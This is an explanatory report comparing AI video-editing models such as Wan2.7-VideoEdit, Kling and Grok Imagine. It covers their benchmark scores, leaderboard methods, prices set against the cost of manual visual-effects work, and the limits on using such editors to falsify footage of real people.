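Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena*, which cites Alibaba's Wan3.0 repository, gives a maximum of 20 reference files for the model, compared with four images for Wan2.7-VideoEdit. These files can apparently include audio, because Atlas Cloud advises users to explain what each image, clip or audio file should control. That might help a film company that wants to use its own actor's recording of a new line, although Atlas Cloud does not describe matching lip movements to a recording. The Wan2.7 suite has a separate editing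 model, whereas Atlas Cloud's customers edit through Wan3.0's reference-to-video mode, with the source clip as the main reference.

Seedance 2.0 can change regions, characters, actions and sound in an existing video, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. It can also replace the subject with one from a reference image, and generates dialogue and sound effects together with the video. Gemini Omni Flash accepts text, images, audio and video. RCTV notes that it is free inside YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create, so it reaches people who would never use an API.

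Much like Wan2.7-VideoEdit, Kling and Grok Imagine take a source clip and a free-form instruction. *VEFX-Bench* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used both models this way to build a large collection of edits.

The prices in the table come from *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, an autumn 2026 leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They are the makers' own API prices for generating new 1080p video, converted here from per-minute to per-second rates. An edit may cost more if the maker also charges for the source clip, as Alibaba does with Wan2.7-VideoEdit.

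| Model | How the user specifies an edit | Price per second of new video |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Source clip and instruction | $0.14 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Any mix of text, images, audio and video | $0.15 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | Source clip and instruction | $0.18 |
| Wan3.0 | Source clip, instruction and up to 20 reference files | $0.20 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | Source clip and instruction | $0.25 |
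| Seedance 2.0 | Source clip and instruction, with an optional reference image | $0.37 |
| Runway's editing tool | One edited frame | Part of all paid plans |

ByteDance's newer Seedance 2.5 costs $0.57 a second, about four times as much as Kling 3.0 Omni. Prices change quickly, and comparisons from early 2026 are already misleading. RCTV called Grok Imagine the cheapest commercial API at $0.07 a second, but its output was then limited to 720p. Grok Imagine 1.5 costs more than three times as much at 1080p, which makes it more expensive than Kling 3.0 Omni.

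Customers who want to run an editor on their own machines have fewer options. HappyHorse's website describes the model as fully open-sourced, but RCTV found that Alibaba had not yet released the weights. Alibaba also had not published weights for Wan3.0 when Atlas Cloud counted the company's open models in August. The open editors in Gao and colleagues' comparison are UniVideo and Alibaba's VACE.

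### Editing one frame and carrying the change through

With Runway's tool, the user edits a single frame and the model applies the change to the rest of the sequence. A director who wants to make an actor's grey coat red can try several reds on a still image and choose one before the model produces the video. With Wan2.7-VideoEdit, the director has to describe the red in words or supply a reference image, and sees the result only when the whole clip is finished.

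Gao and colleagues built a similar process from separate tools. They changed the first frame with Nano Banana Pro, a Google image editor, then gave it to VACE, which carried the change through the remaining frames. They used this process to change style, visual effects and object features, which are edits for which a still image can show most of what the user wants.

A still image is much less useful for edits that unfold over time. It cannot contain a line of dialogue or a camera path, and it shows only one moment of an action such as drinking soup. Like any reference image, it also shows an object from only one side. If the chosen frame comes before the train enters the picture, it cannot show the train's removal. A written instruction can cover all of these cases, but it leaves more for the model to interpret.

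### Chains of specialised tools

A third approach divides an edit among several programs, each built for one task. Gao and colleagues used such chains for the kinds of edit in which objects, people or the camera move:

- **Removing an object.** SAM 2, a program that outlines objects, marks the object in every frame. A person corrects the outlines, and a removal model fills in the background.
- **Moving or resizing an object.** SAM 2 cuts the object out, and a language model works out from the instruction where it should go and how large it should be. One model fills the gap it leaves, and another inserts it in its new position.
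- **Changing a person's movement.** A program reduces the person to a moving skeleton. A language model works out how the skeleton should change, a human checks the new poses, and Alibaba's Wan-Animate generates the video.
- **Moving the camera.** A language model translates the instruction into one of several predefined camera movements, such as a pan or an arc. ReCamMaster or a similar system then renders the scene along that path.

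The chain lets people correct intermediate results. If SAM 2 includes part of the platform in its outline of the train, a person can fix the outline before the removal model starts. Wan2.7-VideoEdit doesn't let people make corrections partway through an edit.

This control is laborious because someone has to choose the right chain, check the masks and poses, and keep several programs working together. Combined requests are also awkward, because a different chain handles each part. An instruction to remove the train, make the woman wave and move the camera would pass through three chains, with the same build-up of faults that *CoVEBench* found in successive edits. A single model can at least attempt all three changes in one pass.

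### Editing while the video plays

Most editing models, including Wan2.7-VideoEdit, need the complete source clip before they start. *JoyAI-Video-Edit*, which JD's researchers published in August 2026, describes a 16-billion-parameter model that edits in real time. The model processes the video in short chunks, using the incoming footage and its own earlier output to produce each one. It doesn't require the video's length in advance, so it could edit a live broadcast, for example by changing the background behind a presenter.

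The speed comes partly from needing only two denoising steps, compared with 30 or 40 in some of the editors described earlier. Developers usually reduce the number of steps by distillation, in which they train a fast model to imitate a slow one. With so few steps, a model has little chance to correct its mistakes and can lose details of the source video. JD's researchers therefore use a form of distillation that ties the fast model's output to the source.

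Working in chunks causes two more problems. During ordinary training, a model may work from correct earlier frames, but in use it works from its own output, which contains errors. The errors can also accumulate, so that a face or a colour drifts from the original over several minutes. JD's researchers address both problems by training the model to work chunk by chunk and over long stretches of video.

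Even if the training works perfectly, a real-time editor cannot look ahead. When it removes the train, it has to invent the landscape behind the train immediately, even if the train leaves the picture five seconds later and reveals the real landscape. The invented hills may then suddenly turn into different ones. An editor that receives the whole clip can copy the real hills into the earlier frames. This is usually worth a few minutes' wait for a finished film, but a live broadcast can't wait.

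### VEFX-Bench: ten editors on 300 tasks

Gao and colleagues published the broadest comparison of commercial editors in April 2026. They first collected 5,049 edits by various commercial models, open models and chains of tools, and had trained people rate each edit from 1 to 4 on three separate scales:

- **Instruction following.** A 4 means that the edit is complete and correct, a 1 that it failed or contradicts the instruction.
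- **Rendering quality.** This covers blur, flicker, distortion and implausible movement.
- **Exclusivity.** This is close to what other researchers call preservation. A 4 means no clear change outside the requested edit, and a 1 means that more than three other things changed or that the model rewrote the whole scene.

The ratings show that an edit can look good without following the instruction. About 79 per cent of the edits scored 3 or 4 for rendering, but 41 per cent received the lowest possible score for following the instruction. Another 28 per cent received the highest, so most edits either failed completely on this measure or did well.

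Changes to the camera angle were the hardest, averaging 1.76 for instruction following on a scale where 2 means a partial edit with a major error. Changes to the number of objects averaged 2.09, and style changes scored highest, at 2.87. *CoVEBench* also found camera edits hardest and style edits easiest, using different clips, models and judges, so this pattern is probably real.

#### How the overall score works

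The researchers used the human ratings to train an automatic judge, which then scored ten editing systems on 300 new tasks. To combine the three scores for an edit, they first convert each from the range 1–4 to the range 0–1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. If $i$, $r$ and $e$ are the converted scores for instruction following, rendering and exclusivity, the overall score is

$$S = 1 + 3\,\left(i^2\, r\, e\right)^{1/4}$$

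The square gives instruction following twice the weight of either of the other two scores. Because the formula multiplies the scores, one very low score pulls down the overall result. Gao and colleagues give the example of an instruction to turn an apple into a banana. A model that returns the clip unchanged deserves a 1 for following the instruction but can still get a 4 for both rendering and exclusivity. The ordinary average would be 3, even though the model edited nothing. With the formula, $i$ is 0 and the overall score is 1.

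| Model | Instruction following | Rendering | Exclusivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling O3 Omni | 3.033 | 3.588 | 3.043 | 3.057 |
| Kling O1 | 3.040 | 3.534 | 2.976 | 2.985 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 2.817 | 3.319 | 2.923 | 2.912 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.811 | 3.421 | 3.088 | 2.766 |
| Grok Imagine | 2.606 | 3.346 | 3.376 | 2.723 |
| Luma Ray3 | 2.702 | 3.403 | 2.705 | 2.717 |
| UniVideo (open) | 2.294 | 3.266 | 3.091 | 2.516 |
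| Wan 2.6 | 2.012 | 3.317 | 2.446 | 2.146 |
| Luma Ray2 | 2.038 | 2.532 | 1.363 | 1.804 |
| VACE (open) | 2.027 | 3.172 | 1.180 | 1.775 |

Kuaishou's two Kling models came first and were clearly better at changing the number of objects and their features. Grok Imagine changed the least outside the requested edit but was weaker on camera work. Wan2.7's predecessor, Wan 2.6, produced pictures about as clean as Grok Imagine's but was the worst of all ten systems at following instructions.

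The paper did not test Wan2.7, which Alibaba had released less than three weeks before it appeared, and the project's *VEFX Bench* leaderboard still did not include the model on 2 May. Its result cannot be inferred from Wan 2.6's, because Alibaba probably improved its editing considerably between the two versions. Wan2.7 passed 82 per cent of the questions about instructions in *CoVEBench*, which would be surprising for a model that followed instructions as poorly as Wan 2.6.

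#### Limits of the test

The automatic judge agrees fairly well with people. On 849 edits it had not seen in training, its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.75 without any special training. The judge's typical error on a single edit was about half a point, but random errors of that size largely cancel out over 300 tasks, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.03 in a model's average score. Kling O3 Omni's lead over Wan 2.6 is 30 times as large, but Seedance 2.0, Grok Imagine and Luma Ray3 could easily rank in a different order in another test.

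A systematic error would not cancel out. The judge's training data includes edits by Kling, Grok Imagine, Wan 2.6 and Luma Ray2, among others, but its list of commercial systems does not include Seedance or Runway. The judge might therefore be less accurate on edits by those two. It also samples only four frames a second, at roughly 632 by 632 pixels, so it can miss a brief flicker or garbled lettering on a distant sign.

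Runway Gen-4.5 and Seedance 2.0 did not complete all 300 tasks because of restrictions on what they accept. The researchers corrected the three separate scores for the missing tasks but calculated the overall score only from completed ones. Runway ranks third overall but would rank fifth by the average of its corrected scores. The test also used Runway's Gen-4.5 rather than Aleph, the company's editing model.

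VACE hardly changed the clips in *CoVEBench*, but here it had the worst score for exclusivity, meaning it changed nearly everything. The two teams probably gave it the source clip in different ways. A model's score in any such comparison can therefore depend as much on how the testers set it up as on what it can do.

### How Elo scores work

The editing leaderboards rely on people's preferences instead of an automatic judge. A voter sees two edits of the same clip, made by different models from the same instruction, and picks the better one without knowing which model made it. From many such votes, a statistical model calculates an Elo score for each editor, a kind of rating that chess players also use. If two editors have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the usual formula for the chance that a voter prefers editor A is

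$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two editors with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred by voters. A 12-point lead raises the higher-rated editor's chance only to about 52 per cent, so neighbours on a leaderboard can be practically equal. A 100-point lead raises it to about 64 per cent, about the same as xAI reported for its own model against Runway Aleph. Human raters in xAI's tests preferred edits by Grok Imagine 1.0 in 64.1 per cent of comparisons with Aleph and 57 per cent with Kling O1, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

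An Elo score is meaningful only relative to other scores on the same leaderboard. PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* mentions a score of 1,762 for Wan 2.7 in a discussion of video generators. Wan3.0's score of 1,189 for editing is on a different scale, so the gap between the two doesn't show that Wan3.0 is the weaker model.

A model's score for generating video is not a reliable measure of how well it edits video. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for turning pictures into video with sound, Seedance 2.0 has 1,121 points and Kling 3.0 Omni has 1,004, so voters would prefer Seedance about two times out of three. But Kling did better in Gao and colleagues' editing test. Editing tests how well a model preserves its source material far more than generating a video from a photograph does.

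### What the editing leaderboards show

Two organisations run leaderboards for video editing. One is Arena, which began by comparing chatbots. VO3 AI's *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed* reported that Grok Imagine ranked first and Kling O3 Pro second when Arena's Video Edit leaderboard opened in March 2026. Wan2.7 could not have been on it, since Alibaba released the model in April. That ranking also no longer describes the competition. On 1 December, Arena (2026) listed Kling 4.0, released in November, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash among its models for generating video.

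Artificial Analysis runs the other leaderboard. Atlas Cloud reports that Wan3.0 led Artificial Analysis's ranking for editing with sound in August 2026, scoring 1,189 ± 7 from 5,225 votes. Atlas Cloud sells access to Wan3.0, so it has an interest in publicising the result. It doesn't give the second-place model's score, so the size of the lead is unknown.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the test, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The August score came from 145 source clips. The current set has 217, including 89 new ones, 30 of which are real footage. The company also dropped 17 of the old tasks, partly because some asked for additional scenes instead of changes to existing ones, and in October it changed how it calculates scores. Wan3.0's score of 1,189 therefore can't be compared with scores on the current leaderboard.

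The new version covers much of what Alibaba advertises for Wan2.7-VideoEdit. It divides edits into five groups:

- objects and backgrounds;
- light, style and visual effects;
- the movement of people and the camera;
- sound effects and new dialogue;
- combinations of several changes.

Each group now supplies about a fifth of the comparisons, so sound and dialogue count as much as adding, removing and replacing objects. This favors editors that handle speech well. They have no such advantage in a separate ranking for editing without sound.

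Artificial Analysis counts only votes from evaluators it has vetted, which makes it hard for a maker's fans to push up a score. Refusals can still distort the scores. Some models decline to edit clips that show real people or copyrighted material, or to change what somebody says. Artificial Analysis scores these models only on the tasks they complete and adds a note. A model that would do badly at new dialogue therefore loses no votes if it refuses all such requests, so a customer who needs dialogue has to look at the results for dialogue tasks.

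### Why Kling and Grok Imagine change places

People preferred Grok Imagine to a Kling model in xAI's own tests and on Arena's first leaderboard, but Gao and colleagues' judge ranked both Kling models above Grok Imagine. xAI has an interest in its result, but Arena does not, so bias alone is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

Part of the difference may come from what people care about. Grok Imagine beats Kling O3 Omni on only one of the three scales, exclusivity. If rendering and instruction following counted equally, exclusivity would need about twice the weight of either for Grok Imagine to tie. Voters may well give it that much weight, since a familiar face that changes in the edit is easier to notice than a missing detail from a long instruction. The clips, settings and exact versions also differed, and any of these could have affected the order.

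The right balance between making the requested change and preserving the rest of the clip depends on the job. An advertiser who asks for a different jacket on a well-known actor will reject any clip that alters the actor's face. Someone making a quick social media video may not mind a different wall in the background if the requested joke works.

### Wan2.7 against its rivals

*AVE-Compass* is still the best direct evidence on Wan2.7. In its tests, Wan2.7 followed instructions better than HappyHorse, Gemini Omni and Seedance, but was worse than HappyHorse and Gemini Omni at leaving the soundtrack unchanged. These results put it among the better video editors of mid-2026.

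How Wan2.7 compares with Kling is less clear. Wan2.7 did better than Seedance in *AVE-Compass*, and Kling O3 Omni did better than Seedance 2.0 in *VEFX-Bench*. Wan2.7 and Kling could still differ greatly in quality, and the two studies used different tasks and scoring. Wan2.7 is also hard to compare with Runway, Grok Imagine and Luma Ray3, none of which appeared in *AVE-Compass* or *CoVEBench*.

The leaderboards may never show where Wan2.7 stands, because Artificial Analysis removes models from its editing rankings when a newer version replaces them, and Wan3.0 has succeeded Wan2.7. Customers can still compare the models directly. Atlas Cloud recommends that they run at least three of their own clips through each model with the same wording: one in which hands handle an object, one with a change of light or setting, and one with an added subject. This is a small sample, but it tests the models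 on the footage that customers want to edit.

Price is one reason to include Wan 2.7 in such a test. On Arena's image-to-video leaderboard, the median clip cost $0.80 with Wan 2.7 and $2.00 with its successor, Wan3.0. If editing prices differ by a similar factor, a customer could make two attempts with Wan 2.7 for less than the price of one with Wan3.0.

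## Does it cost less than conventional post-production?

Wan2.7-VideoEdit is likely to cost less than manual work when an artist would need more than an hour or two for the job and the model gets it right within a few attempts. The fee for a five-second clip is $1.00 to $1.50, which would pay an effects artist for less than two minutes. But somebody still has to write the instruction, check each result and repair the faults, and on professional footage that labour usually costs far more than the fee.

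Alibaba Cloud presented the Wan2.7-Video suite in its launch announcement as an answer to the "high cost of traditional post-production", but gave no figure for that cost or for any saving. The model's prices and typical wages in visual effects are public, so a customer can estimate the saving for a particular job.

### What one edit costs

Alibaba charges by the second for both the source clip and the output, so a five-second edit makes ten billable seconds. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, as it stood in late November 2026, gives these rates:

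| Region and option | Per second, 720P | Per second, 1080P | Five-second edit, 720P | Five-second edit, 1080P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.6 yuan | 1 yuan | 6 yuan | 10 yuan |
| Singapore, "global" | 0.6 yuan | 1 yuan | 6 yuan | 10 yuan |
| Singapore, "international" | 0.733924 yuan | 1.100886 yuan | 7.34 yuan | 11.01 yuan |

With the "international" option, Alibaba processes the job outside the Chinese mainland and charges about 22 per cent more at 720P and 10 per cent more at 1080P.

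The odd decimals in the last row come from converting dollars to yuan. Alibaba Cloud published a dollar price list on 1 April 2026, two days before it launched the editor. The list includes Wan2.6's text-to-video model, which has the same yuan prices as Wan2.7-VideoEdit and costs $0.10 a second at 720P and $0.15 at 1080P internationally. Dividing the yuan prices by the dollar prices gives 7.33924 yuan to the dollar at both resolutions. A five-second edit in Singapore therefore costs $1.00 at 720P and $1.50 at 1080P.

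The same list gives the Wan2.6 model's prices under the global option as $0.086012 and $0.143353 a second. Alibaba Cloud's product page for the editor shows the same numbers as Tokyo prices in yuan, about a seventh of the Beijing prices, so Alibaba has almost certainly put the wrong currency on them. If so, a five-second edit in Tokyo costs about $0.86 or $1.43, equivalent to the Beijing price.

Alibaba doesn't charge for reference images or failed jobs, but it counts a job as failed only if it returns no video. If a customer asks the model to remove a train from a bridge and it leaves the train in or removes the bridge too, the customer still pays full price. Trying the model also costs money, since Alibaba no longer lists a free allowance for it in any region.

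Under the billing formula, trimming a clip before uploading it also saves money. A customer who uploads ten seconds and asks for only the first three back would pay for 13 seconds. Cutting the clip to three seconds first reduces that to six.

Cost rises in proportion to a scene's length. A ten-second clip costs $3.00 at 1080P in Singapore, so a single pass over a one-minute scene, split into six jobs, costs $18.

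Some of Alibaba's other editing models are cheaper. Alibaba charges only for output video with the older Wan2.1-VACE, so a five-second edit costs about $0.50 in Singapore, half as much as with Wan2.7-VideoEdit at the same resolution. Wan3.0 has the same list price as Wan2.7-VideoEdit at 720P and a higher one at 1080P, but in November Alibaba was offering 30 per cent off. With the discount, a five-second edit in Beijing cost 4.2 yuan at 720P and 8.4 yuan at 1080P, less than with Wan2.7. The large price gap between Wan2.7 and Wan3.0 on Arena's image-to-video leaderboard therefore doesn't apply to editing, and price alone is no longer a reason to choose Wan2.7.

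HappyHorse 1.0 costs 9 or 16 yuan for the same edit. Even so, Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation and editing*, a guide to choosing a model, recommends HappyHorse for ordinary edits and Wan2.7-VideoEdit for copying effects or camera movements.

### What effects artists earn

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* puts the occupation's median wage at $49.06 an hour in May 2025. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1014.00* shows that a tenth of these workers earned $28.17 an hour or less and another tenth earned $85.15 or more. Film and video editors, whom the Bureau groups with camera operators, had a median of $75,100 a year, or about $36 an hour for a full-time worker.

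The US figures are an incomplete measure of what an edit costs. They exclude the self-employed, who hold 63 per cent of jobs in the occupation, and they cover only wages, while an employer also pays for equipment, software, office space and benefits.

The British creative workers' union Bectu surveyed freelance animation and effects artists between November 2024 and January 2025. Its *Rate Card 2025* (2025) reports a median of £230 a day for artists with up to three years' experience. The median rises to £270 for those with at least four years, £335 from the seventh year and £360 from the tenth. Rates also vary within each group. A quarter of the least experienced artists charge £310 or more, which is above the median for the next group.

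For short jobs, daily costs are higher than these figures. Prospect's *Animation & VFX Rate Guidance for Film & TV 2022* (2022) advised freelancers to ask for about 30 per cent more when a project lasts a week or less, and to charge separately for equipment and software licences. At that higher rate, an artist with four to six years' experience would cost £351 for an eight-hour day, or about £44 an hour. A company that can hire only by the day pays the full £351 even for a two-hour job.

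The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that AI can help artists complete some tasks faster, which may reduce demand for them. Yet it projects almost no change in their number, from 51,900 jobs in 2025 to 51,800 in 2035. This does not suggest that the Bureau expects AI to replace most manual effects work, but the projection also covers animation and games, so it is only weak evidence about the cost of editing film.

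### Three jobs done by hand

The time a manual edit takes varies so much from shot to shot that an average would be misleading. The steps involved show why some shots take longer than others.

#### Removing an object

In a larger effects company, several specialists may share this job. The typical job titles in an occupational standard from Skills England, the government's skills agency, include roto/prep artist, matchmove artist and junior compositor. For the train clip, their work would go roughly as follows:

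1. The matchmove artist tracks the camera's movement, so that anything the team adds will stay fixed to the landscape.
2. The roto artist outlines whatever passes in front of the train, such as a tree or a signal post, because it has to stay in the picture.
3. The prep artist makes a clean picture of the landscape without the train, using other frames where possible and painting the rest.
4. The compositor lays the clean landscape over the train, puts the tree and signal post back in front, and matches the light, blur and film grain.

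If the camera stands still and the clip includes a moment before the train arrives, an artist can use one frame without the train to fill in the background for the whole shot. If that takes half an hour, the work costs about $25 at the US median wage. A moving camera, drifting smoke and branches in front of the carriages make the job take much longer. Five seconds of film at 24 frames a second contain 120 frames. At an assumed two minutes a frame, outlining and painting would take four hours and cost about $196.

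The model's fee depends only on length and resolution, not on how complicated the shot is, so the possible saving over conventional post-production is greatest on complicated shots. But those shots also require the model to generate the most new material, which leaves an editor with the most to check.

#### Changing a line of dialogue

A new line is cheapest to add when the audience can't see the speaker's mouth, because no one has to edit the picture. The actor records the line in a studio, and a sound editor adjusts its timing and matches it to the acoustics of the original room. If the production recorded speech separately from the music and effects, the sound editor can replace the line without changing anything else.

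When the mouth is visible, somebody has to change it too. An artist might find another take in which the actor makes similar mouth shapes, track that mouth onto the face and blend the edges. Otherwise the artist has to build and animate a digital mouth, or the production has to film the line again. A close-up of a moving head is much harder to edit than a distant figure, because viewers can see small errors in the lips, teeth and skin.

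Recording the line means paying for the actor, the studio, a sound engineer and often a director. Hiring the actor may cost more than the actor's fee. In the US, the commercials rate sheets from the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA (2025), include a pension and health contribution of 23.5 per cent, or 19.95 per cent at a discounted rate.

Wan2.7-VideoEdit could replace both the recording session and the work on the mouth for $1.50. This would save a lot of money if the generated voice were good enough, but there is little evidence that it is. Producers who want the actor's own performance still have to pay for the session.

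#### Changing a camera move

With editing software, an editor can zoom in or pan across 4K footage in minutes if the final film is in a lower resolution. Changing the viewpoint even slightly takes more work. Artists first calculate the original camera path, then build a rough 3D model of the place and project the footage onto it. They film this model with a virtual camera and paint in the surfaces that the original shot didn't show.

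A full orbit around an actor is rarely practical this way, because the artists would have to create too much that the camera never filmed. The usual alternative is to film the scene again. The Directors Guild of America's *Minimum Salary Schedule* (2024), which covers the year to June 2025, sets a director's minimum pay for a single day's work at $5,942 on a high-budget feature and $4,243 on a short film or documentary.

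If the scene includes visual effects, the production may also need specialists on set. Bectu's *VFX Freelance Shoot Crew for Film & TV 2022 Rate Card* lists minimum weekly rates of £2,500 for an on-set effects supervisor and £1,400 for a data wrangler, who records details such as camera and lens settings. These rates are in addition to the cost of the actors, camera crew, location and equipment.

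The director's minimum of $5,942 alone would pay for almost 4,000 five-second edits at 1080P. That comparison exaggerates the model's saving, because a production normally films several shots in a day. If the crew is returning to the set anyway, one more shot may add little to the bill.

Camera edits offer the largest potential saving of the three jobs, but they are also among the edits that models most often get wrong. A director can reasonably spend a few dollars trying the model before booking a crew, but cancelling the reshoot before seeing the result would be much riskier.

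### A formula for the total cost

The full cost of an AI edit includes the fee for every attempt and the labour around it:

$$C = n\,p\,(s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}) + w\,(h_0 + n\,h_c + h_r)$$

The first part is Alibaba's bill, where $n$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the price per second, and $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the lengths of the source clip and the output. The second part is labour, where $w$ is the hourly cost of the person doing the work. The hours are $h_0$ for preparing the clip and writing the first instruction, $h_c$ for checking each result and revising the instruction, and $h_r$ for repairing the chosen version.

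In this example, a five-second edit at 1080P in Singapore costs $1.50 per attempt, and the artist earns the US median of $49.06 an hour. The assumed times for a professional shot are 15 minutes for preparation, 5 minutes for each check and 30 minutes for the final repair. A company should replace these with its own times. The last column converts the total into hours of the artist's time.

| Attempts | Alibaba's fee | Labour | Total | Equivalent manual work |
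|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $40.88 | $42.38 | 52 minutes |
| 5 | $7.50 | $57.24 | $64.74 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| 20 | $30.00 | $118.56 | $148.56 | 3 hours 2 minutes |

With five attempts, the model saves money only if the artist would need more than 1 hour and 19 minutes to do the whole job by hand. Using it would cost more than the half-hour train removal even if the first attempt succeeded, and less than the four-hour version even after 20 attempts.

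Labour costs more than Alibaba's fee in every row. The fee makes up under 4 per cent of the total for one attempt and about 20 per cent for 20 attempts. Halving the fee would save $3.75 on a five-attempt edit, less than the cost of five minutes of the artist's time.

#### When the fee matters more

The $1.50 fee equals the cost of about 1 minute and 50 seconds of the artist's time. If checking each attempt takes longer than that, labour will cost more than the fees, however many attempts the edit needs. At 720P, the break-even time is about 1 minute and 13 seconds.

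For casual users, the fee can exceed the cost of labour. Someone making a joke for social media might spend five minutes on the instruction and a minute checking each result, and repair nothing. If their time is worth the same $49.06 an hour, the fee and the labour each reach about $9 at six attempts, and the fee is larger after that. People who count their own time as free pay only the fee.

A small business without a staff editor can't hire a professional for just 52 minutes. In Britain it might have to book a junior freelancer for a day at £299, which is the £230 median rate plus the supplement for short jobs. Even 20 attempts are cheap by comparison, provided the business can accept the result without repairs.

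#### Which assumptions matter most

The artist's wage has little effect on the comparison, because higher pay makes both methods more expensive. Twenty attempts cost as much as about 3.5 hours of manual work at $28.17 an hour, or about 2.8 hours at $85.15.

Repair time has a much greater effect on cost. If the final repair takes four hours instead of half an hour, the cost of the five-attempt edit rises from $64.74 to about $236, which would pay for 4.8 hours of manual work. For many removals, an artist might as well have started from scratch. It makes sense to estimate before starting a repair whether it will be quicker than doing the whole removal by hand.

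The formula also assumes that the artist does something else while the model is running. If the artist waits three minutes for a result, that time costs $2.45, more than the fee. Submitting several attempts at once avoids most of the waiting, but then the artist can't use the faults in one result to improve the next instruction.

### How many attempts to budget for

If each attempt has the same independent chance $q$ of success, it takes $1/q$ attempts on average to succeed. Wan2.7 completed about 57 per cent of individual edits in *CoVEBench*, which would mean fewer than two attempts on average. If edits succeed independently, the estimated chance of completing all three edits in the same clip is about 18 per cent, which would mean between five and six attempts on average.

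A budget should allow for bad luck as well. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

To have a 90 per cent chance of success, the user would need 3 attempts for the single edit and 12 for the three edits combined. At 1080P, the fees would be $4.50 and $18.

These figures are probably too optimistic for difficult edits. Attempts with the same clip and instruction are unlikely to be independent, because whatever caused the first failure is still there. If the model replaced the wrong dog, a new random seed may not help. An edit can also pass a benchmark's checks without being good enough for a cinema screen. An artist who sees the same mistake three times should change the instruction or the method instead of paying for more attempts.

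A much higher estimate comes from people who generate shots from scratch. *上海交大推出世界叙事模型，沪上影视工业锚定技术话语权* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University found that professionals using leading video generators needed an average of 20 to 50 attempts to get one shot that met basic requirements. In high-end productions that required precise control, the success rate was below 50 per cent. People in the industry call the process "drawing cards", after mobile games in which players pay repeatedly in the hope of a rare card.

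Under the assumptions above, 50 attempts would cost about $316, of which $75 is Alibaba's fee. The same money would pay for almost six and a half hours of manual work, so a routine removal would often be cheaper by hand.

The figure is a poor guide to Wan2.7-VideoEdit, however, because in most edits the source clip already supplies the people, set, movement and framing. A video generator has to invent all of these, and a flaw in any of them can spoil the shot. The figure may be more relevant when the user wants a new camera path or copies a movement into a new scene, because the model then generates most of the picture.

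The researchers also had a reason to emphasise the problem, since they were launching their own solution. Their World Narrative Model turns a director's script, storyboard and reference pictures into a 3D plan that sets the objects' positions, the actors' movements, the camera path and the lighting. An existing generator, such as Kling, Seedance or Wan, then produces the video from the plan. The team says this cut the number of rounds to three or fewer, and that more than 80 per cent of professional users were satisfied. The article does not include the number of users or shots behind either result.

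Three attempts instead of 20 would cut the total in the formula from about $149 to $54, but this omits the time a director spends adjusting the 3D plan. If that takes two hours longer than writing an instruction, the extra $98 of labour cancels out the saving.

### What the price does not include

A conventional effects team can work on a shot of any length at the camera's full resolution, whereas Wan2.7-VideoEdit is limited to ten seconds and 1080P. Alibaba's other models allow longer clips, up to 15 seconds with HappyHorse and 30 with Wan3.0, but a production that needs a 4K master still has to enlarge the result or combine it with the original footage. The time this takes counts as repair time, as does the time spent joining the pieces of a longer scene.

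The model also returns a single finished video, an MP4 in H.264, which discards some detail to save space. The file has no separate layers for the people, the background and the added objects, and no record of the camera path. An effects artist who builds a shot by hand normally keeps all of these, so a colleague can later darken a coat or move a sign without redoing the rest.

Layers save the most money when a client asks for changes. If the client approves a new hat but wants it slightly smaller, an artist with the hat on its own layer can resize it in minutes. With Wan2.7-VideoEdit, the user has to generate the clip again, and the new version may change the hat's colour or the actor's hair, because even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same video.

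Each round of comments can therefore cost nearly as much as the first edit. If the client asks for changes twice, and each new version takes five attempts and another half-hour repair, the total rises from $64.74 to about $170. With manual work, most of the cost is in the first version, and each correction costs less.

A production can combine the two methods to reduce this risk. It might use the model to show the client several versions of the hat at 720P, for $1.00 each, and then have an artist build the chosen one conventionally. The AI versions replace sketches and discussion, and their faults matter less because they don't appear in the film. If one of them is good enough to use, the artist can cut out the hat, lay it over the original footage and keep it as a separate layer for later changes.

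## What limits its use to falsify footage of real people?

Editing can make a false video more convincing than generation can, because the source clip supplies most of the realistic detail. A video generator has to invent a person's gestures, voice and surroundings, and a mistake in any of them can reveal the fake. In Alibaba Cloud's dialogue example, the edit changes what two girls say but keeps their voices. A similar edit could make a politician at a real press conference appear to announce something else. Other recordings of the event would show the same room, clothes and people, and would differ from the edited clip only in the words.

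The model's technical limits offer only a little protection. A ten-second clip is long enough for a damaging sentence. Wan2.7 failed more than 40 per cent of the edits in *CoVEBench*, but someone making a fake can discard the failures, and viewers may not notice small faults on a phone screen. Alibaba's screening, its contracts, the labels on the output and the law are stronger limits.

### Screening

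Alibaba Cloud checks written instructions, reference images and finished videos, according to its April API reference. A request that fails returns one of two errors. In Alibaba Cloud's list of error codes, "DataInspectionFailed" means that the system has blocked suspected sensitive content in the input or output. "IPInfringementSuspect" evidently refers to suspected infringement of intellectual property, such as a copyrighted character.

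The April reference does not list the source clip among the inputs that Alibaba checks. *Wan 2.7 -- Edit a video* documents how developers can also use the model through Qwen Cloud, another Alibaba service. Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* describes broader checks. It states that an automatic system, which customers don't have to turn on, screens the inputs and outputs of every API request for harmful, illegal or inappropriate content.

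Screening works best when the content itself is objectionable, as with nudity or violence, but a false statement can look harmless. If an edit shows a man accepting a job offer that he refused, nothing in the picture or the instruction shows that this is false. The API has no field for proof of consent, and its documentation describes no separate check for real people. Some rival models block edits that change what people say.

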